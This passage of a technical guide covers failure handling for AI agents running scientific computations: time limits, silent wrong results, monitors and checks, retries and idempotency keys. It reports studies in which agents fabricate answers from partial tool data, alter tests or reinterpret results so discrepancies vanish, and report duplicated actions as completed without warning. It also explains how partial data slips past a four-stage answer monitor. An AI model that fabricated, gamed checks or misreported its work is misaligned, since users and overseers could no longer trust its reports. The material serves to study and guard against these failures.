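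The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only prompts a model to read the log, it costs a few cents, and the model can let run B continue. If the rule kills the job, run B loses hours of work just before it would have finished. So it makes sense to let a rule stop a job directly only when the evidence is unambiguous, such as forces above 100 eV/Å.

### Setting a time limit

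No set of rules catches every stuck job, so each job also needs a time limit. A shorter limit wastes fewer hours on runs that will never succeed, but it is more likely to kill runs that would have succeeded.

Suppose that 15 out of 100 similar jobs are still running after six hours, and that three of them would finish within the next two hours. Extending the limit to eight hours would then cost about 27 hours of computing: 24 for the twelve jobs that don't finish and about three for those that do. Each extra result costs nine hours. In general, the extension is worthwhile as long as

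h(t) × V > 1

where h(t) is the chance per hour that a job still running at time t will finish, and V is the number of computing hours that its result is worth. In the example, h is 3/27, or 0.11 per hour, so V has to exceed nine hours. V is low in a screening study, where another candidate can take the place of a lost one. It is high for a binding energy, which needs all three of its terms.

Möller and colleagues faced this choice when their agent searched 1,512 molecules for a small energy gap between two excited states. Each evaluation had a two-hour limit. Of 44 evaluations, 39 succeeded, with a median time of 6.5 minutes. One molecule with 47 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) exceeded the limit, and the campaign program killed its run. That run took about two of the 7.1 hours spent on all evaluations. The agent then explained the trade-off of a longer limit, and the human operator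 kept the two-hour limit.

That choice was reasonable because the limit was already 18 times the median, and two more hours would have been enough to evaluate about 18 typical molecules, while the large one might still not have finished. The same limit was harder to justify in another of their campaigns, on cobalt complexes, where so few candidates succeeded that each result was worth more computing time. The median evaluation there took 17 minutes, only six of 14 candidates succeeded, and one of the failures was due to the limit.

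A time limit should be based on measured run times. Before the molecule search, the agent estimated from the file timestamps of a trial run that the excited-state step took about 30 seconds. The operator found in the server logs that it had taken about 11 minutes. A limit of ten times the agent's estimate, about five minutes, would have killed the trial run.

Time limits can also bias a study, because the runs they cut off are not a random sample. *Molecular conformer search with low-energy latent space* (2022) reports relaxations of many shapes of each molecule, with a cap of 200 steps. All structures of the amino acid cysteine converged within the cap, but 5–20% of the structures of larger molecules did not, and the study excluded them. A limit that grows with the size of the molecule would reduce this bias.

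Some monitors extend a job's time limit when it makes progress. AutoDFT gives each VASP calculation four hours, but it resets the clock during some types of calculation. In a vibrational calculation, each new displacement resets it, and in a calculation with fixed atoms, 20 electronic steps are enough. This protects long jobs that are running properly, but a job can also complete steps without getting closer to an answer. For example, an SCF cycle that swings between two densities can complete 20 steps, so the job still needs a cap on the total number of steps.

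Wang and colleagues did not set a fixed run length for their 15 simulations. After each of the 120 segments, they used fixed rules to decide whether to continue, without calling a language model. The simulations needed between 2 million and 42 million steps, with a median of 12 million. Six would have stopped too early if all had run for the median length. Running all of them for 42 million steps would have taken 630 million steps in total instead of 219 million.

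Even so, a limit stopped one healthy run. The simulation program kept counting steps across restarts, but the orchestrator compared this total with a limit meant for the current stage alone. The total had reached 60.1 million steps, but the current stage had used only 18 million. Wang and colleagues corrected the count and resumed the run, which passed the tests 6 million steps later. Similarly, a time limit for a cluster job should start when the job starts running, not when it enters the queue.

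A job that reaches a limit can still keep its work. Fei and colleagues capped the time and the number of ionic steps, and had the code save its state and stop in an orderly way. Of their 50 main relaxations, 21 met the force target. They kept the other 29, which had reached a stable energy but not the force target, and labeled them "best-effort". They describe the study's main trends as qualitative to semi-quantitative, partly for this reason.

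## Detecting failures that look like success

A job can finish within its time limit, return exit code 0 and still give the agent a wrong number. A monitor that watches only the process can't detect this, so either the agent must question the number or a separate check must test it. In two fault-injection studies from autumn 2026, researchers deliberately caused tool failures and measured how often agents noticed.

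### Agents that accept partial data

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks, each with a known answer and a second way to reach it. They injected a fault into the first call to a chosen tool and ran each task three times with each applicable fault type. This produced 2,100 faulted runs across four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

The agents found the right result in 45.6% of the runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least (5.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B most (25.9%). Claude Haiku recovered nearly twice as often as Llama-3.1-70B, 62.9% against 33.0%, but both fabricated in about 19% of runs, so a model that solves more tasks doesn't necessarily fabricate less. The type of fault made a bigger difference than the model:

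| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Non-zero exit code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
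| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The figure for partial data is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it had no effect, for example because the tool returned a single row that could not be cut. The recovery rate after a denied permission was low partly because the test had a rule against changing file permissions. Without that rule, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct results on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%.

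Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on them. One might instead expect agents to fabricate after many failed retries, when they are running out of steps. The outcomes for persistent faults, sorted by how often the agent retried the same visibly failing call, don't support this:

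| Retries | Runs | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

However, the table does not show that retrying makes agents more honest. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so runs with such calls all fall into the first row and raise its fabrication rate. When a tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Counting repeats of the faulty call gives better evidence of silent ingestion. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated that call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

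In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the content the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. Between partial data and a denial, the rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, which often invented an answer even after an explicit denial.

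### Agents that miss a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separately measured whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. The 1,920 trials used 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Each faulted trial contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a corrupted value that kept its format. The corruption might shift a number by 20 to 60 percent or drop an item from a list. The six models were the standard and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

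Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, only 32 points below the rate for corrupted values, so some of the apparent detections of corruption may be false alarms that happened to be right. Many errors in simulations are much smaller than 20 percent, and agents would probably miss more of those.

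The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the standard versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ measurably. The gap in detection was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, while DeepSeek's was small enough that it could be due to chance. A language model judged detection from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and changed its plan without saying so was counted as having missed it. This may explain part of the pattern.

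After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They usually changed the arguments between calls, and only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials contained three identical calls in a row.

Kraishan's recovery score compares the final state of the environment with that of a fault-free run. Corruption hardly affected it. Runs with a corrupted value matched a fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. But when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes its report and not the environment. A scientific study's main output is its report, so this score would miss most of the harm.

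Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested three newer OpenAI models, although these are no longer the company's latest. The agents had to count records in a catalogue that, in some runs, silently mishandled queries, for instance by ignoring a condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna reported a wrong count in 89.4%, 62.3% and 59.0% of these faulted runs, respectively. Sol did worst, though it scored highest (98.6%) when the catalogue worked properly. The catalogue returned only a number, so the agents could discover the fault only by sending further queries.

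Such faults also occur in real services. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them returned a wrong result with a success code. One returned a count 691 times too large because it ignored a misnamed filter.

### Plausible but wrong results in astrophysics

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for cosmology, on eighteen tasks. Fourteen required a calculation with CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background. With access to CAMB's documentation, the system scored 0.85 out of 1 on average. Without the documentation, the score fell to 0.15, and in about 47% of trials the system used mostly correct parameters but produced wrong numbers.

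Even with the documentation, the agent failed two tasks almost every time. In one, it omitted a setting that controls how the output is scaled in most trials, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, it correctly calculated a quantity for every angular scale but then averaged the values into a single number.

The remaining four tasks were closer to research. In one, the agent fitted supernova data to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the current expansion rate, H₀. The dark-energy share matched the published value. However, supernova data alone can't determine H₀, because a change in the expansion rate can be offset by a change in the assumed true brightness of the supernovae. The agent assumed that H₀ was equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90, and the value it reported as a measurement essentially reflected that assumption. Its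 mistake was reporting this value without a warning. Rawat and Flek also criticise the agent for fitting H₀ at all, but the prompt in their appendix asks for it.

In another task, five runs estimated the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. The results differed by a factor of nearly 800, and none agreed with the published value. Three runs also gave an implausible concentration, a measure of how strongly the dark matter gathers towards the centre. None of the five flagged this. In a task on gravitational lensing, four of five runs produced no usable result, and the fifth was about 5% too high.

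The system used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, and attempted each research task five times, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the errors are good test cases for automatic checks. An error of 100,000 is far outside any plausible range, and comparing the five galaxy runs would have exposed their disagreement. For H₀, a program could compare the spread of the fitted value with the spread assumed before the fit. Values spread evenly between 50 and 90 have a standard deviation of 40/√12, or about 11.5. If the fitted H₀ has nearly the same standard deviation, the data have added almost no information.

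### Checks on the physics

Ordinary code can run many checks as soon as a tool returns a result. Each covers only one way of being wrong:

| Check | Example | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The simulation reached the requested end time | A full-length run of the wrong material |
| Convergence | The energy changed by less than the threshold | An SCF cycle that settled into the wrong magnetic order |
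| Units | The input value is close to the requested one after conversion | The right value in the wrong region of the model |
| Conservation law | The total amount of each element stayed constant | A run at the wrong temperature |
| Physical range | The concentration of the dark matter lies between 2 and 30 | A value of 12 where the true one is 7 |

Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, describe a system that separates completion from credibility. It simulates the microscopic structure of metals. One component checks that the simulation reached its end, and another, called the Skeptic, tests the result against physical laws. When a metal is heated, its larger crystal grains absorb smaller ones, so the number of grains N falls. The Skeptic checks that the simulation starts with the requested number of grains, N₀, and that N never rises. It also checks the growth law

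1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = k·t

by fitting a straight line, which has to explain at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90). For an alloy that separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions, the total composition may drift by at most one part in 100,000, and the free energy has to fall.

In a test with 25 grain-growth tasks, 19 simulations completed with measurable growth, but only 15 of them passed the Skeptic's tests. A system that checked only for completion would have accepted the other four.

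Manna and colleagues also tested whether the whole pipeline could recover a known input, the activation energy that determines how the growth rate depends on temperature. They set it to 0.23 eV, so fitting the results from several temperatures should return that value. One set of runs gave 0.296 eV, 29% too high, although its straight-line fits met the R² threshold from 600 K upwards. The result reached 0.228 eV only after 1,000 simulations and a correction for the limited size of the simulated sample. So passing the growth-law test doesn't guarantee an accurate activation energy.

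A check's tolerance determines which errors it can catch. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a multi-physics simulation system that compares the rock permeability in the input file with the requested value and accepts any difference up to a factor of 12. This catches a confusion of darcies with millidarcies, a factor of 1,000, but not an error by a factor of five. The system also accepts a result only if at least one physics check applies to it. Without this rule, a simulation for which nobody had written a check would pass automatically.

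Agents left to design their own checks often test the format and completeness of an output file but not whether the scientific result is correct. In one case from *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, an agent checked the row counts and format and calculated the bulk velocity. It never checked that velocity against the required precision of eight significant figures, so it missed that the export had lost digits. *SciWorkBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find damaged cells and doublets (two cells recorded as one) in gene-expression data. Its checks confirmed that the output covered all cells in the right format, but did not adequately test whether the analysis had separated the two groups.

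A person with domain knowledge still has to decide what to check. *Magnolia* (2026) presents an agent for computational chemistry and acknowledges that the agent can't automatically detect a wrong result from a program that exits successfully. The paper treats the choice of what to verify as part of the scientific knowledge that the system builds up over time.

### Recomputing a result independently

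A second calculation can't reveal an error that it repeats. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses agents that write finite-element programs, which calculate how structures deform, and then test their own code. In one task, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and carried the mistake into the program and the expected test results. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of five benchmark checks. In another 30 cases, 12% of those analysed, the agent changed a test or reinterpreted its result to make a discrepancy disappear.

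Running the same DFT input twice may not reveal an error, because both runs may converge to the same wrong state. A different starting density, a second DFT code or a limiting case with a known answer provides a more independent test, but each requires another calculation. Comparing the problem in the input file with the problem the researcher wanted to solve takes less computation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) describes a program that compares equations, boundary conditions and coefficients item by item, without running the simulation or using a language model. This check depends on a correct description of the intended problem.

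For databases, Dip and colleagues recompute a count through extra queries to the same service. If A and B are two conditions, the following must hold:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, 45 of them from the liver, but ignores the tissue condition in a query. It then returns 120 both for human liver samples and for human samples not from the liver. The sum is 240 instead of 120, so the orchestrator can detect that the catalogue didn't apply the condition. The check misses errors that cancel out in the sum. If the catalogue counts every tissue whose name begins with "liver", it might return 50 and 70, which add up to 120 even though the correct counts are 45 and 75.

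### Soft exceptions in biology

Biological software often fails without properly reporting the cause. In *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Sinclair, Meigooni and colleagues (2025) call such failures "soft exceptions". In their system, which designs small proteins that bind to disease-related ones, a molecular-dynamics run may crash with the message "Particle coordinates NaN", meaning a position is no longer a valid number. The cause could be a poor starting structure, wrong parameters for an atom or an unstable simulation engine, and restarting only sometimes helps.

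Other soft exceptions are silent at first. Many older programs can't read protein structures in the newer CIF format, so a pipeline has to convert the structures to the PDB format. The conversion can appear to succeed but write corrupt lines that later crash a different program. An agent that sees only the crash may use up its retries on the wrong tool.

Sinclair and colleagues use quality-assurance agents to investigate such cases. For a simulation, the agent looks for overlapping atoms and coordinates of zero, and it can calculate the force between every pair of atoms. For a predicted structure, it looks for atomic clashes, formatting errors and missing scores. It adds its findings to the record of the scientific hypothesis, and a reasoning model then decides whether to restart the task or move on to another. The reasoning model also decides when the force calculation is worth the compute.

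This design helps diagnose failures the system has already noticed. To catch a corrupt file before it causes a crash, the pipeline would need an automatic check after every conversion, such as comparing the numbers of atoms and chains before and after. Sinclair and colleagues report that 787 of 842 designs for one target passed quality control and later checks, but they don't report how many faulty designs the checks missed. The reasoning model could also loosen a check, and did so for a known peptide that the default settings rejected for having too many charged residues. Sinclair and colleagues compare this to an expert's judgement, but the same freedom would let a model loosen a check that had correctly rejected a design.

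### A four-stage check on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor to their agents. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step once an error has appeared and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor runs up to four tests:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
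2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** For a sum, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This runs before grounding can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked.

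After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more. An earlier version of the check asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model could not verify the numbers, but code can compare them with the tool outputs.

The full monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift stage, fabrication was 13.4%. The benefit varied by model. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its correct recovery rate also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, mostly to review individual steps, compared with the agent's 11 steps.

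With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift stage it didn't fall at all. The sales table from Kaynar and colleagues, whose true total is 48,750 dollars, shows why. Suppose it has six rows with these invented values:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in dollars | 12,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 | 6,750 | 5,500 | 4,500 |

The tool returns only the first three rows, and the agent reports a total of 32,000 dollars. The recomputing stage adds 12,000, 11,000 and 9,000, gets 32,000 and accepts the answer. It would have rejected the true total if the agent had guessed it. The grounding stage passes the answer because the number follows from the tool output. The restating stage doesn't apply because the answer contains a number, and the drift stage passes the answer because the agent answered the right question.

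All four tests compare the answer with the data the agent received, but none checks whether those data are complete. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted, because it starts only after an error appears.

A separate query for the number of rows would solve the problem in this example, because the orchestrator could compare the result, six, with the three rows it received. Scientific tools often allow the same test. A non-linear molecule with n atoms has 3n − 6 vibrations, so methane, with five atoms, has nine. If a parser finds only five and the agent calculates the vibrational energy from them, the result will be too low, but counting the vibrations exposes the error. Such counts would also help in computational biology, where *BixBench3* (2026) lists analyzing fewer samples than the task specified as one way agents fail.

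### Prompts and written reasoning

Changing the prompt takes much less work than building a monitor. Kaynar and colleagues tested a short instruction telling agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. In a separate test, they made the agents act without writing out their reasoning first.

| Version | Correct | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
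| Original agent | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38% |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32% |

The honesty prompt helped when the agent had detected a failure. After a denied permission, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. The prompt did not help with partial data, because the agent treated its answer as correct. Kraishan's prompt, which told agents to check every result briefly, had no measurable effect either. Detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, though the test covered only one pair of models.

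When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication increased for every model and every fault, probably because writing about a result gives an agent a chance to notice that the result looks incomplete. Kraishan found that reasoning versions of models noticed fewer faults, but the two findings are compatible because Kraishan added extra deliberation before the answer, while Kaynar and colleagues removed the ordinary written steps.

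A more specific instruction worked far better in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED before it answered. This cut dishonest answers (false excuses as well as fabrications) from 14.10% to 0.87%. But the failures in this test were visible in the tool's reply, for example as an empty field, garbled characters or the word "REDACTED". Half a sales table contains no such sign, so an agent would probably mark it as OK.

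### Warning the agent or withholding the result

When a check fails, the orchestrator can attach a warning to the result or withhold the result from the agent. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested warnings, using a program that learns rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive, and warns the agent when a result breaks one. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with faulty tools, the warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The warnings also listed other tools the agent could use, and without that list the gain disappeared. In a separate test, the program detected only 46% of faults that the rules weren't designed for.

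Dip and colleagues found that warnings had little effect on seven open models in counting tasks. The models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs without any guard and in 70.1% with a warning based on the query check. Many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the agents to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong counts to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% between models. When the orchestrator withheld the failed result and accepted only counts that had passed the check, 1.7% of answers were wrong. Accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%.

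The newer models responded differently to warnings. After a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 11.3% of runs, Terra in 53.9% and Luna in 63.2%. Withholding kept the rate at or below 1.4% for all three. When Dip and colleagues instead told these models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%.

Withholding turns most fabrications into acknowledged failures, but it doesn't find the right answer. For the open models, correct answers in faulted runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues also let the orchestrator repair counts automatically using other queries. On new types of fault, this produced more correct answers than withholding, but 49 repairs were wrong and still labeled "verified".

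Dip and colleagues withhold a result only when it breaks a rule that must always hold, and give a warning when it breaks a rule learned from examples. In a simulation, a violation of mass conservation beyond numerical error would justify withholding the result. A value outside the usual range calls for a warning and a second calculation, because it may be a real discovery.

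## Deciding whether to retry

When an orchestrator detects a failure, it can run the same step again. This often works if the fault is transient, but it wastes time if the fault is persistent and can do harm if the first attempt actually took effect. A retry policy specifies which errors to retry, how many attempts to make, how long to wait between them, and who decides.

### The parts of a policy

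AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds a retry policy into the software kits that programs use to call its services. AWS's *Retry behavior* sorts errors into three classes. After a transient error, such as a lost connection, the kit retries almost at once. After a throttling error, which means the service is refusing requests because it receives too many, the kit waits longer before retrying. The kit returns other errors, such as invalid input or denied access, to the calling program without retrying. By default it makes at most three attempts, including the first, and the calling program receives only the final outcome.

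One policy rarely suits all of an agent's tools. AWS's *Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* lists identical retry rules for every tool as a common mistake. A policy for DFT calculations on a cluster might look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Event | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A node dies during the run | Run the same job on another node, at most twice | Orchestrator |
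| The scheduler refuses connections | Try again after growing waits, at most nine times | Orchestrator |
| No answer arrives after a job submission | Send the same request again with the same idempotency key | Orchestrator |
| The input file contains a misspelt keyword | Don't repeat the job; correct the input | Model |
| The SCF cycle runs out of iterations | Don't repeat the job; change the settings | Error handler or model |
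| The computing account has expired | Stop | Person |

Some models would retry too rarely if every decision were left to them. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error in the tool's message, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. An orchestrator can retry these calls itself without using any tokens, as long as repeating them is harmless.

### How long to wait

The usual waiting rule is exponential backoff with a cap and random jitter. Before retry number r, counting from zero, the program waits

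wait = u × min(M, b × 2^r)

where b is the base delay, M is the cap, and u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew each time. AWS uses a base delay of 50 milliseconds for transient errors and one second for throttling, with a cap of 20 seconds.

Doubling the delay keeps a client from flooding a service that is already overloaded. The cap keeps the delays from growing too long to be useful. With a base delay of one second and no cap, the twelfth retry could come 34 minutes after the eleventh. The random factor, called jitter, spreads out retries from clients that failed at the same moment. Because a cap alone would let a client keep retrying forever at the longest interval, Amazon also limits the number of attempts in almost all cases, as the Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains.

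AWS's delays suit web services, and a cluster needs longer ones. If the scheduler is down for maintenance, an orchestrator could start with a base delay of 30 seconds and a cap of 30 minutes. Five retries would then cover only about eight minutes on average, and nine would cover about an hour. These waits use no computing time because no job is running. When a ten-hour calculation keeps crashing, the computing time it uses depends on the number of attempts and hardly at all on the delay between them.

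Backoff spreads out a short burst of requests, but it relieves a long overload only if waiting reduces the total number of requests, as Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, explains in *What is Backoff For?*. Waiting has this effect when a few clients each finish one request before starting the next, as an agent does when it waits for every reply. If an orchestrator instead submits a thousand structures on a fixed schedule, backoff doesn't reduce the total, because new first attempts keep arriving while the old ones wait. Such a study also needs an overall cap on retries or a circuit breaker, which blocks calls to a failing tool.

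### How evidence of a persistent fault builds up

Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is persistent. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 faults are persistent, the rest are transient, and each retry clears about half of the remaining transient faults. Of the 700 transient faults, about 350 remain after one retry, 175 after two and 88 after three. All 300 persistent faults also remain, so after three retries they make up 77% of the roughly 388 faults left.

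In general, let q be the share of persistent faults and p the probability that a transient fault clears on each retry. All the persistent faults survive k retries, while a transient one survives with probability (1 − p)^k. Bayes' rule then gives

P(persistent after k failed retries) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^k)

The chance that the next retry succeeds is p times the probability that the fault is transient. For q = 0.3 and p = 0.5:

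| Failed retries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the fault is persistent | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% | 87% | 93% |
| Chance that the next retry succeeds | 35% | 27% | 18% | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Another retry is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of the result, exceeds the value of the resources it uses. If a result is worth as much as five runs of the calculation, the chance has to be above 20%, so the orchestrator should stop after two failed retries. Because the chance only falls, a retry that isn't worthwhile now won't become so later. The same rule allows many more attempts when a retry takes a second and the result is worth hours.

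The orchestrator should use the error message to update q, the probability that the failure is persistent, before any retry. A misspelt keyword puts q close to 1, so even one identical retry is pointless. If a node died and only 2% of such failures are persistent, the probability of persistence is still only 14% after three failed retries. An orchestrator can estimate q and p for each type of error from its own logs.

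The formula assumes that retries are independent, which is false when they follow each other too quickly. If a file server is down for an hour, three retries within a minute provide little more evidence than one. Backoff therefore makes each failure more informative and also reduces the load. The way a run fails is also evidence. If a job crashes at the same iteration with the same energy on two different nodes, the input is a more likely cause than the hardware. The orchestrator should then stop repeating the calculation and consider changing its inputs.

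### Retries inside retries

Attempts multiply when several layers of software each have a retry policy. When an agent calls a wrapper, which calls a workflow manager, which runs a DFT code, there are three layers that can retry. If each makes three attempts, a persistent fault leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs. For a ten-hour calculation, that is 270 hours rather than the 30 expected from any one layer's limit. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the general formula as Xⁿ for X attempts at each of n layers. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a five-layer case in which three attempts at each layer multiply the load on a struggling database by 243.

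Retries can multiply even when the layers have different limits. Huber and colleagues allowed their error handlers up to five restarts, or six runs in total. An agent that called such a workflow three times could start 18 relaxations, though its history would show only three calls.

For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at a single layer. Retrying at the top layer is simple but may repeat work that already succeeded. If a binding-energy calculation is missing only the water molecule's energy, there is no reason to relax the surface again. In a scientific pipeline, the layer closest to the failed step should therefore retry it and, if the retries fail, return an error that the layers above don't retry.

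That error should include the number of attempts. With the values of q and p used in the table, an agent that believes it has seen one failed run would put the probability of a persistent fault at 30%. If the layer below has already retried twice, the correct probability is 63%.

### When no answer comes back

A timeout is ambiguous when the call was meant to change something. A job submission that gets no reply may have been lost, carried out or delayed. Resubmitting is right only if the request was lost. Otherwise it creates a duplicate.

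Checking the queue before resubmitting is sensible, but it can't always prevent a duplicate job. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the original request is lost for good, so any policy that completes the task must eventually resubmit. In the other, the original request is delayed until after the time of that resubmission. Every check before then returns the same answer in both situations, so the policy also resubmits in the second, and the job runs twice. Checking alone is safe only if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive.

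Li also measured how agents handle such faults in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The simulation included six services, among them billing, email and software deployment, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs. They usually checked, found nothing and tried again too soon. Of the runs in which agents had duplicated something, they reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain, so the user got no warning.

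Waiting longer before the check works if the delay is short and predictable. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an assumed limit of one hour led to exactly one execution in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

The share of runs in which each action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when software below the model silently retried every call that timed out or returned a server error. Each lost reply led to a duplicate action before the model received any sign of a problem. A more careful safety layer checked for an existing result before it allowed an identical retry, and told the model so. This layer raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate for delayed requests from 50% to 71%. The model requested human help less often and relied on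 a check that couldn't detect a request still on its way.

### A cluster job submitted twice

An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and returns the original outcome for any repeat. The caller can then safely resend the request even when the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

Without a key, an agent might submit a job to relax a titanium dioxide surface, lose the connection, find nothing in the queue and submit the job again. A minute later, the scheduler lists both jobs. At best, the second wastes ten hours of computing. If both write to the same directory, they overwrite each other's files, and the parser may combine the energy from one run with the structure from the other.

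With a key, the same accident is harmless:

1. Before the first attempt, the orchestrator creates the key "relax-tio2-7f3a" and saves it with the planned job.
2. It sends the key and the batch script to a small submission service on the cluster. The service stores the key, submits the script and records job number 4817 beside the key.
3. The reply gets lost, and the orchestrator sends the same key and script again.
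4. The service finds the key and returns 4817 without submitting anything.

If the original request is late rather than lost, the repeat claims the key first and the late request has no effect. A duplicate job is still possible if the service crashes after submitting the job but before recording its number. To handle this, the batch script can start by creating a directory named after the key. The file system lets only one job create the directory, and any other job that finds it already there exits.

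The key identifies one intended run. If job 4817 starts and then fails because its node crashes, a rerun needs a new key, because submitting with the old one would only return the failed job's number. The orchestrator also has to keep the key on disk so that it doesn't submit the job again after restoring an earlier checkpoint.

Some systems compute the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a short code, called a hash, from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes keys computed from selected input fields. If a key repeats within 24 hours, the system returns the stored first result.

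*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of computed keys when agents use them. A model writes its request anew on each retry, so the content may differ and the key may no longer match. For example, the model might write a force threshold as 0.02 eV/Å the first time and 20 meV/Å the second. A key that includes a time interval can also fail to match if the retry falls just after the interval ends. Keys can also match when they shouldn't, so a researcher who deliberately runs the same simulation twice to measure its random variation could get the first result back. A key that the orchestrator creates once per intended job avoids these problems. The service must also remember the key for long enough, and 24 hours may be too short for a job that waits in a queue for days.

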